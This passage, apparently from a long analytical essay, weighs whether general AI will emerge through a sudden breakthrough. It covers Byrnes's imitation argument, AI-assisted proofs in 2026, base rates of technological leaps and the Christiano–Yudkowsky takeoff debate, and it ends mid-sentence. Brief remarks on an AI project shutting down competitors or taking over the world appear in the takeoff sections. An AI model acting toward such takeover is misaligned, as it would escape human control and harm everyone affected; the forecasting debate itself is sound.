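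Experts disagree about how hard this is to fix. Google researchers tried a design called Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Their test model beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes a model forget a little less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods which update the weights may be closer than people assume. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and memory will solve much of the problem without any breakthrough.

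People are also much better than language models at learning from few examples. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without any redesign of their brain. He estimates that a language model trains on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A program with unlimited practice can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent. Ndea, the company he co-founded in 2025, tries to combine deep learning with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. His tests separate people from machines less clearly than they once did, since leading models went from solving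 almost none of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to solving most of it by November.

The claim that AI cannot go beyond human text is the most ambitious of the four. Byrnes illustrates it with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines a real country of human geniuses sealed inside a building for a hundred years, with a virtual world to explore but no contact with anyone outside. They would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't think a sealed building full of language models would produce anything comparable.

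Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), has a similar complaint. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) he and David Silver argued that human data was approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, and that future systems should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They proposed relying more on an existing method. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a larger change. He works on "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop, and he thinks general intelligence may come from deep learning but not from language models.

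Byrnes's example of a long project is for an AI to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He thinks present systems can do parts of this but need people to assign tasks and keep the project on course. Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this gap has narrowed since he wrote. It is also the hardest of the four gaps to connect to one missing idea, because a system could fail at running a company for many reasons.

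### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes thinks several of these gaps have one cause, which is that language models get most of their ability from imitation. In his view, when a model meets a situation similar to one in its training text, it does what the people in the text did. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that such a system can copy what a learner knows at a given moment but not the process of learning. The argument has five steps.

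1. Take a program that really does learn, such as the one DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. It chooses a move, sees what happens and permanently adjusts its weights. Over a million rounds of the game Breakout it goes from random play to skilled play.
2. Let a transformer watch all of this, and train it to predict the program's next move. Then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by following its own predictions.
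3. To keep improving as the program did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed. It would have only its activations to work with, which are the temporary numbers it computes as it processes an input.
4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, such as Solomonoff's, could manage this, because the Atari program is one of the hypotheses it considers. A transformer can only settle on whichever of its own possible computations comes closest.
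5. The only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning produce is to carry them out. Anyone who does that is running a learning algorithm and is no longer relying on imitation.

The same applies to imitating people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe both today and after he has studied an introductory subject for a month, because its training data contains both kinds of text. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during the month, at least in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

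He accepts that a model can learn a little from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and that this learning can match a small number of weight updates. The dispute is about how much a model can learn this way. As a test, he proposes training a language model on data from which every trace of linear algebra has been removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asking it to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail because every sentence in the books explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another, and the model has to make sense of them in a single forward pass, the fixed series of steps that produces one token.

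One commenter replied that models don't have to understand everything in one pass. A model can reason in writing, produce an explanation that suits it, and use that in later passes. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful explanations. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in so few steps to a system that has never seen a matrix. A human student succeeds, he argued, because her brain changes over the weeks she spends on the book. The commenter still thought it plausible that some text would work for a near-future model, however inefficiently, and added that automating AI research might not require learning on this scale.

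According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive, but it would test his view far better than most arguments about whether AI is "really" creative. Without its result, the limit on serial steps seems a good reason to expect models to be inefficient but a weaker reason to expect them to fail, since they can write many tokens.

Another commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out AI that does eight hours of expert programming, which involves navigating an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this isn't what he means by learning. He argued that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but this reply makes his claim harder to refute, because almost any success can be described afterwards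 as recombination.

A further objection is that humanity didn't build science within single lifetimes either. Each generation learned what it could and taught the next. AI companies can similarly train each new model on the best work of the previous one. Byrnes expects this to go wrong, because the models would make mistakes, train on them and become more confident in them. That problem is serious where nobody can tell good work from bad, but much less serious where a program can check the work and throw out the errors.

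In February 2026 Byrnes narrowed his position. He had been saying that language models would plateau, but he withdrew the word because it implies that they stop improving in every respect. Chess programs haven't plateaued, he noted, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says that on some dimensions language models will never match a human brain. He also said that their current abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been made to predict them. As an example of what would still be hard for them, he suggested a strange programming language that he might spend a year inventing without putting any of it online.

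This revision is reasonable, but it weakens the case that an essential idea is missing. If language models keep improving at most valuable tasks, their remaining weaknesses could matter very little or be decisive. Byrnes leaned towards thinking the models couldn't take over the world without the missing ability, but said he had no strong opinion.

### Reinforcement learning and the mathematics of 2026

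The main reply to the imitation argument is that leading models no longer learn only by imitation. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the reasoning that led to successful ones. A successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. AlphaGo Zero went beyond human Go knowledge in much the same way.

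Byrnes has conceded to a reader that he sometimes confused claims about models trained only to imitate with claims about finished models. His point about copying a learner still holds, because the weights are frozen once reinforcement learning ends. But reinforcement learning undermines the broader idea that human text limits how capable a model can become, and three results from 2026 are directly relevant to that idea.

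The first, in May, concerned a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

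In July, the model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a function that uses polynomials to turn several numbers into several others has an inverse also made of polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, who gave it to the model. Several independent mathematicians then verified the result.

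An AI model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, although people chose the problem and announced the answer. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The discovery therefore counts against the view that AI only recombines known solutions, though finding one counterexample is different from building a new theory.

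Work on the Riemann hypothesis took much longer and involved more people. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that controls how prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. An earlier attempt by Claude failed, but in August it produced a new result about the zeros as an unplanned by-product. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee helped Claude write it in Lean.

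Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of part of this research. A copy of Claude, acting as coordinator, gave another copy an idea to develop for limiting where the zeros can lie. The second copy worked alone for about three and a half hours. It found that the suggested approach didn't work, then reached its claim by using the same mathematical object in a way the coordinator hadn't suggested. This is a small example of the kind of initiative that critics say AI systems lack.

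Alpöge's timeline for the full proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a relevant result, to 16 November. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him near the end.

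His main example concerns an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields. The argument depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

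The proof is certainly correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof after several separately written programs had checked them. How much credit belongs to the model is less certain, because the evidence is the account of one participant, whose employer sells Claude. But an expert clearly chose the direction, and he says the model supplied ideas he didn't have.

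It is harder to say whether those ideas are new in the sense that matters to Byrnes. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both already known. Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

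Developers normally freeze a model's weights before people use it. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during those six weeks, it built a very large body of new mathematics on top of its own earlier results, using files and notes as its memory. Byrnes had predicted that models would do badly at this kind of cumulative work when the new material isn't in their weights. Lean may have helped a great deal, because a model can rely on a proved lemma without having to understand it again each time. Most fields have nothing like Lean, and Williams notes that a system able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

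### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when he wrote, to show that an important discovery can go unmade for a long time. This part of the analogy still holds, since a proof was there to be found from 1859 through 2025.

He then considered the objection that anything so hard to find must be extremely complicated, and replied that many proofs are elegant in hindsight. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't support this reply. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it massively, probably soon. If they do, the analogy will become somewhat stronger, though a short proof would still be weak evidence that intelligence has a short explanation.

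Byrnes also asked whether the problem would have been solved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, as they have on AI, and said it might or might not have. Companies did then spend heavily on AI that can do mathematics, and the problem was solved within about eighteen months of his essay. More awkwardly for him, the decisive tool was a language model. If language models can help find a proof that nobody had found, they might also help find whatever idea they lack.

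### How far back a new approach branches off

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even if language models can't become generally intelligent, general intelligence isn't necessarily far away, though many people infer that it is. He treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. A new paradigm would branch off from this tree, and the further back it branches, the longer we should expect to wait for it.

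Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In one common version, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+T}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an equally large advance has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. An advance as large as deep learning has an even chance of arriving within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. If the new approach had to branch off in 1967, the same formula would give an even chance within 59 years and a 25% chance within about twenty.

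| New approach is as big a change as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander thinks the recent branches are much more likely. The brain is a neural network, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. Even LeCun, as Astral Codex Ten describes his view, thinks the first general intelligence may come from deep learning. On these numbers, someone sure that language models are the wrong approach should still think there is a fair chance that the missing advance will arrive by about 2030.

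The formula is crude because it uses a single interval from the past and its answer depends on which events count as major. An advance as large as the transformer also might not be the one that general intelligence requires, and several might be necessary. Alexander has some reasons to expect a shorter wait, since there are far more AI researchers than before and AI can increasingly contribute to the research. The numbers are too weak to support a forecast, but they do show that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply a wait of decades.

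He also thinks a new paradigm would reach full size quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the necessary computers now exist. AI companies already have other proposals but see no reason to risk money on them while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try them and, after a few months of confusion, continue from where language models had stopped.

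This last step assumes that someone already has the right idea, or is close to it. Byrnes would disagree, since decades of work have not revealed how the cortex learns. Alexander expects AI to keep progressing at roughly its previous rate once the idea is found, so finding it would cause no discontinuity, while Byrnes expects the new approach to overtake language models very suddenly.

### Whether AI agents could find the idea themselves

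If AI agents did most of the work of finding a new paradigm, the discovery might come sooner and would be part of a process already under way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that agents wouldn't do most of this work. He expected language models to be useful research tools, but not fundamentally different from earlier ones such as Google and the programming library PyTorch.

His prediction depends partly on whether models can choose the right experiments. Researchers could test this by letting a model design experiments, having a fixed coding agent run them, and then letting the model draw the conclusions, so that better programming couldn't explain a better result.

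Even a very good score on such a test would leave some doubt, because doing well on a set task differs from deciding that the whole field is working on the wrong task. A new paradigm may also perform worse than the established method at first, so an agent that follows the scores could abandon it too early. Choosing problems worth working on is probably closer to designing new AI evaluations, the task at which models disappointed METR's staff.

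However, new learning methods can be tested. An agent can train a small model with each method and compare the results, which gives it some of the feedback that Lean gives in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI. Byrnes himself thinks the missing method would need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card to train a system with human-level ability. If so, a company with a large data centre could let its agents try thousands of candidates at once, which would make them more likely to find it.

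Byrnes's second answer is that he may not care who finds the new method, because the dangers that worry him begin afterwards. But who finds it affects the timing. A field that depends on a rare insight from a few people could wait decades for it. Large numbers of capable agents could shorten the wait, even if each remains less original than the best human scientists.

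## Whether the last idea would work all at once

Even if somebody finds the idea that present AI systems lack, the breakthrough argument holds only if that idea soon produces a very capable system, without a long series of weaker systems in between.

### A large insight and a missing component

A technology can improve abruptly because of an important discovery, or because someone adds a minor part that an otherwise complete machine needs in order to work. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of abrupt improvement from a discovery. Fission releases far more energy from a given weight of material than any chemical reaction, so no series of improvements to TNT could have led to the atomic bomb.

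Even so, the bomb took years to build. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. In between, the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices. Grace lists this spending among the possible causes of the leap, along with the new physics, the critical mass that a chain reaction needs, and the late understanding of the science, which came when a bomb was already worth developing on a huge scale. One writer in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks people give the physics too much credit, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another objects to explaining away such an obvious leap. Both have a point, since the bomb was a leap compared with earlier explosives but came more than six years after the idea.

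A missing component is a last part, perhaps a minor one, that a system needs before it is of much use. For aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic, that part was range. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed. But it could fly just a few hundred feet. Planes became much faster over the next sixteen years, but they didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly far enough. When Alcock and Brown crossed without stopping in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts measures the leap as 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, although no great discovery had come just before it.

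People who follow the right trend can sometimes predict this kind of leap. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first rocket able to cross was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin, and Grace points out that people watching rockets improve could have predicted this.

*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page about this argument, applies the same pattern to AI. A system might be useless for AI research until it is able to do one particular part of the job, and the first team to reach that level could pull ahead. The page quotes Wei Dai, who argues that John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same design as a typical professor's, so a few small changes might separate a competent AI from a brilliant one. It also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears,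 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but never received the culture that makes those brains useful.

Yudkowsky's position is hard to determine. In his debate with Hanson, he stressed deep architectural insights. But he has also written that a project with a seven-day lead could shut down its competitors, which suggests that the final change might be small.

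The argument that one component is missing doesn't require intelligence to be simple, so the evidence from the genome and the cortex matters much less to it. But it does require a system that is nearly complete and still of little use. Language models are a poor example because they are already useful for programming and research. If they lack only the ability to keep learning after training, adding it might improve them greatly, but it would be improving products that already work. The argument fits better for particular uses, such as running a company without supervision, where one remaining weakness could make a system's other abilities almost worthless.

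### Sudden arrival and explosive growth

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020) distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that general AI arrives abruptly, after a period in which AI systems had little effect. "Explosive aftermath" means that AI improves extremely fast once general AI exists. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI", and notes that people who talk about a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

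General AI could arrive suddenly without explosive growth afterwards. A laboratory might discover a compact method and within a month have a system as capable as a person, but need chips that nobody has built yet to make it smarter. The system's ability would jump once and then grow only as fast as chips improved. Human evolution had a similar result. AI Impacts observes that people reached human-level intelligence without immediately becoming far more intelligent, which is usually attributed to the brain's limits as hardware.

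Explosive growth could also follow a completely gradual arrival. Suppose AI slowly becomes good enough to double the speed of AI research, and it takes another six months to double it again, then three months, then six weeks. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together fit into a single year:

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \cdots = 12 \text{ months}$$

No real process could continue like this forever, but at no point does it need a new idea or a break in the trend.

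In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described how general AI might arrive gradually. Each year AI would take over more of the tasks that people do, while individual systems became broader, worked more independently and planned further ahead. The first system that could do everything a person can might already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other powerful systems might exist alongside it. The day AI became "general" would be like the day a child legally becomes an adult, when the child does not suddenly change.

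Garfinkel thought that people in this scenario would have more time to prepare and would probably see small failures before large ones. He acknowledged that a warning doesn't guarantee a good response, and gave climate change as an example.

### How often technologies leap

To find out how common sudden arrivals are, AI Impacts gathered examples from its own staff, from online searches and from the public, and then looked for measures with enough historical data. It checked 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events produced a leap of more than a century that stood clearly outside the earlier trend:

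- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph
- the second transatlantic telegraph
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987

Leaps of this kind appeared in 32% of the trends and accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Nuclear weapons were equivalent to around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, slightly more than Grace's earlier estimate. The 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked where it expected to find leaps. Four of the ten events also came from closely related records for crossing the Atlantic.

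The average rate of leaps was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in any given decade. Leaps were more common in features, such as size, than in measures of overall performance, which fits the fact that engineers can often improve one feature enormously if they sacrifice others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up when the previous known record was around one mile, but it had a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that soon wore out. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years.

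This is a reason to expect fewer leaps in general intelligence, which is close to a measure of overall performance. The two AI trends in the study also support this, since neither chess ratings nor image recognition had a leap of ten years or more.

To try to avoid choosing technologies that looked promising, Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, ranging from aviation to condoms. He read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample.

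That is below AI Impacts' 32%, but high for a list that nobody had chosen for its leaps. It is also well above the 5% that some participants in the 2021 debates about AI used. Sempere then guessed that a third of his 12 cases would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%.

A commenter on Sempere's post explained why the two percentages aren't comparable. AI Impacts started with possible leaps, dropped those that looked weak after a little research, and measured the remaining strong candidates. Its 32% is the share of those candidates that passed the final test. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates. The two studies had eight technologies in common. Sempere considered nearly all eight plausible cases of a big discontinuity, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three.

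Sempere and AI Impacts also counted different things. "Robotics" covers many separate trends, any of which might jump, while AI Impacts usually examined one number at a time. Sempere checked whether this mattered and found big discontinuities in 24% of his broad categories and 24% of his narrow ones, but the groups were small. He was also less strict, since he read mainly Wikipedia articles and didn't require numerical data. He thought AI Impacts was too strict in some cases, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing in Europe.

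The yearly rates differ for another reason. AI Impacts found a rate of about 0.2% per year among trends that had at least one large, robust leap. Sempere's rate for technologies that had a big leap was higher, about 1%, because he left out printing and started counting no earlier than 1750. AI Impacts' trends sometimes cover thousands of years in which very little happened, so Sempere's choice seems better for a technology under rapid development.

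For AI, Sempere guessed that there was a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point, arriving at perhaps 2% per year if it was going to happen. Those figures imply a chance of about 5.5% within any one decade, since

$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.98^{10}) \approx 0.055$$

He described the adjustment from 8% to 30% as unprincipled, so this is an informed guess and not a measurement.

Neither study directly measures how likely a leap to general intelligence is. A discontinuity in the history of AI might be only in speech recognition, but the breakthrough argument needs one in general ability, around the time AI becomes general. Even a very simple idea might not cause a leap, because most of the simple things people have invented didn't cause one.

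A technology can also jump because somebody suddenly spends far more on it, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. This is less likely in AI, where companies already spend heavily. In 2020, another commenter on Sempere's post calculated that, if spending on computation kept growing at its current pace, a secret trillion-dollar project would be slightly less than four years ahead of competitors that cost about $100 million. So the best comparison is probably with the overall performance of well-funded technologies, whose record suggests that a leap of a decade or more is unlikely. But people who expect a new paradigm think the right comparison is with fission, and a base rate can't settle whether they are correct.

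### Christiano's slightly worse versions

Paul Christiano gave a reason for the low base rate in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. For most valuable things, a slightly worse version is easier to make. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will usually make it first. So a slightly less intelligent AI should come before an incredibly intelligent one, and it would already transform the economy and give its owners enormous profits. If a company could raise a given sum for an AI able to take over the world, a competitor would have raised half as much six months earlier for one able to change the world radically.

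This led Christiano to make the testable prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. But Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, put Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in September 2021, and then the two argued directly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that there would be earlier systems but denied that they would have nearly the same effect, because a system might contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights without being 95% as intelligent. He asked which cryptocurrency had appeared a year before Bitcoin, used almost all of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He added that the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

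He also used the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. A tiny change in a reactor can produce a completely different result by changing the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001.

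The example is correct, but it supports explosive growth better than sudden arrival. When k is just above 1, the number of neutrons rises only slightly in each generation, so the reaction starts slowly and then compounds. Christiano's view allows for very similar growth. The Bitcoin and Wright examples are closer to what Yudkowsky needs because they concern the first useful version of something. But the first version of Bitcoin was worth almost nothing, and the first aeroplane was too weak to matter to the economy. Both became important through years of improvement.

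Christiano made this point about AI in the exchange, saying that what matters is whether people build the first working version before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which Yudkowsky thought had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still almost useless, and he expected coding assistants to become less bad gradually.

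Yudkowsky also cited the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains, and Christiano replied, like AI Impacts, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. Christiano added that AI developers will give up speed or money to get any valuable ability. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution and developers select for different things, but he thought the example still showed that a small change to a brain can add a huge range of abilities. If such changes exist, developers might find one before they have profited much from weaker systems.

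He also doubted that weaker systems would be allowed to have much effect. A machine that designs a vaccine in an hour changes little if approval takes a year, and laws could keep robots from building houses. He expected ordinary economic growth until an AI was able to ignore these obstacles. This is a serious objection to measuring progress by world output, but a weaker one to the claim that ability will improve gradually, because the vaccine machine could get better every year even if nobody approved its vaccines.

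Christiano himself thought a deliberate delay could also create a leap. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then changed their minds one day, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely. AI would have kept improving in the meantime, much as planes got faster before any of them could cross the Atlantic.

Each of them has gained some support since then. Coding assistants improved step by step, and investment rose enormously before general AI arrived, as Christiano had predicted. Yudkowsky's forecast for mathematics was better. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an 8% chance that one would win a gold medal. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal above 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports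 that Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and that OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques.

Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky one bit of credit if this happened, which means treating the result as twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on his own. That seems about right. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but very fast progress can still be continuous.

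### Byrnes's argument that nothing would slow the last step

Byrnes thinks Christiano's argument overlooks a kind of AI that isn't on the language-model path. In *Foom & Doom 1* he considers the obvious reply that such an AI could be useful long before it matched a human brain. Developers can enlarge, speed up and copy an AI, which they can't do with a brain, and they could use these advantages early to compensate for its weaknesses.

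Byrnes answers that a gradual path needs a bottleneck, something that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of research. If the system is easy to enlarge, size can't be the bottleneck, and if it is easy to copy, the number of copies can't be either. The same argument could rule out any single ingredient, but for the path to be gradual, at least one must be slow to fix, and Byrnes can't think of any that would be.

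He also thinks the new AI would look useless until it was nearly complete. Language models were useful early because they imitated human text, but a system that doesn't imitate has to build its understanding from scratch. Children do this when they have to, as when deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. Such a program might spend years at a level nobody finds interesting, and by the time it could hold a conversation, most of the difficult research would be over. With more training, it could then surpass human understanding, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players at Go.

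Language models make the early stage even less visible, because a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't. Byrnes agrees with Christiano that there would be slightly worse versions, but expects nobody to have much use for them.

He attaches three estimates to this argument:

| What Byrnes estimates | His figure |
|---|---|
| Research needed between the first clearly impressive result and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
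| Time between the new approach seeming irrelevant and superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware needed to train a system with human-level ability | about one consumer graphics card |

Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. At the low end of his range, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within a week.

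All three figures rest on argument, since nobody has built the kind of system they describe. The hardware estimate depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he writes that he "won't defend that here", referring readers to another essay. He mentions that older language networks and transformers had different scaling laws. This shows that a new method can change how much computation a given result needs, but it doesn't show whether the next change will be large enough to replace a data centre with one card. The research estimate depends on the simple core he expects to find, on the comparison with game-playing programs, and on his failure to identify a bottleneck. The time estimate mostly follows from the other two, so it adds no independent support.

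Byrnes's conclusion would hold even if his hardware figure were badly wrong. If training took a thousand cards instead of one, many companies could still easily afford it. The length of a training run matters more. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks, which would let one team try about 25 versions a year, each building on the last. If a run took four months, the team could try only three a year, and a design that needed 25 corrections would take more than eight years. He thinks developers would learn to speed up training while the approach was still obscure, partly by running it in parallel. Such a speedup is plausible when the system learns from experience inside a computer, but less so when it must wait for the world to respond.

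His comparison with Go has a weakness, because a system learning to run a company has no perfect simulator to practise in. Slow and ambiguous feedback could be the sort of bottleneck he can't see, since it would hold the system back in some subjects while leaving it impressive in others. Byrnes would reply that people also learn from slow feedback and need far less of it than today's AI does. He adds that once researchers understand roughly how the brain works, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers could help them with the details.

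Image recognition also offers a small precedent for one AI method overtaking another. Neural networks had been a minority approach in the field when the network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012. According to Grace, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend covered just two years of results, and image recognition is much narrower than general intelligence, so Byrnes can reasonably say his case is different. AlexNet still shows that a neglected method can take over a field without putting it decades ahead of the trend.

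Byrnes's argument is most convincing as a warning about evidence. If a new approach gives no useful results until it is almost finished, steady progress in language models can't show that the approach is far away. With rockets, people could have watched the slower trend rise towards the record. But Byrnes's argument is also very hard to test, because he expects no visible progress beforehand. His range of 0 to 2 years is better treated as one possibility than as a forecast.

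### Whether general AI would start at a high level

Another argument for a leap is that general AI would be so new that it might start far above zero on measures nobody had tracked before, which AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the width of an albatross first. Similarly, the weakest possible general AI might already be extremely powerful, because a half-finished one, like half a word processor, would do nothing.

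AI Impacts replies that important new abilities nearly always serve some older purpose. An AI that could transform the economy would also raise the profit people can make from given resources, which they have been increasing for centuries. If general AI were highly capable from the start, this broader measure would jump too, and such jumps are rare. The width of the first aeroplane could start high because almost nobody cared about that measure.

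Nuclear weapons support this reply's claim that an important high start should be visible in other measures. The first bomb started very high, and the leap showed up in an older measure, explosive power per unit weight of material. High starts remain possible, but they should be about as rare as other large leaps. AI Impacts also points out that people have general intelligence well below the best imaginable, so weaker versions clearly can work.

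The ease of copying software doesn't make a sudden leap much more likely, because new programs normally replace slightly worse ones. If somebody releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it in a day, but the world's ability to play music hardly changes. A company that had one general AI could likewise soon run a great many copies. This would greatly amplify a leap in intelligence that had already happened for some other reason, but if each new AI is only a little better than the last, copying just spreads the small improvement faster.

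### Self-improvement as a separate cause

AI that improves AI could produce very fast progress without any new idea about intelligence. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how early systems speed up research a little, later ones speed it up more, and nearly human-level ones do most of the research. It contrasts this with a single key insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into real intelligence with no gradual progress in between.

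The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the difference in a rough formula:

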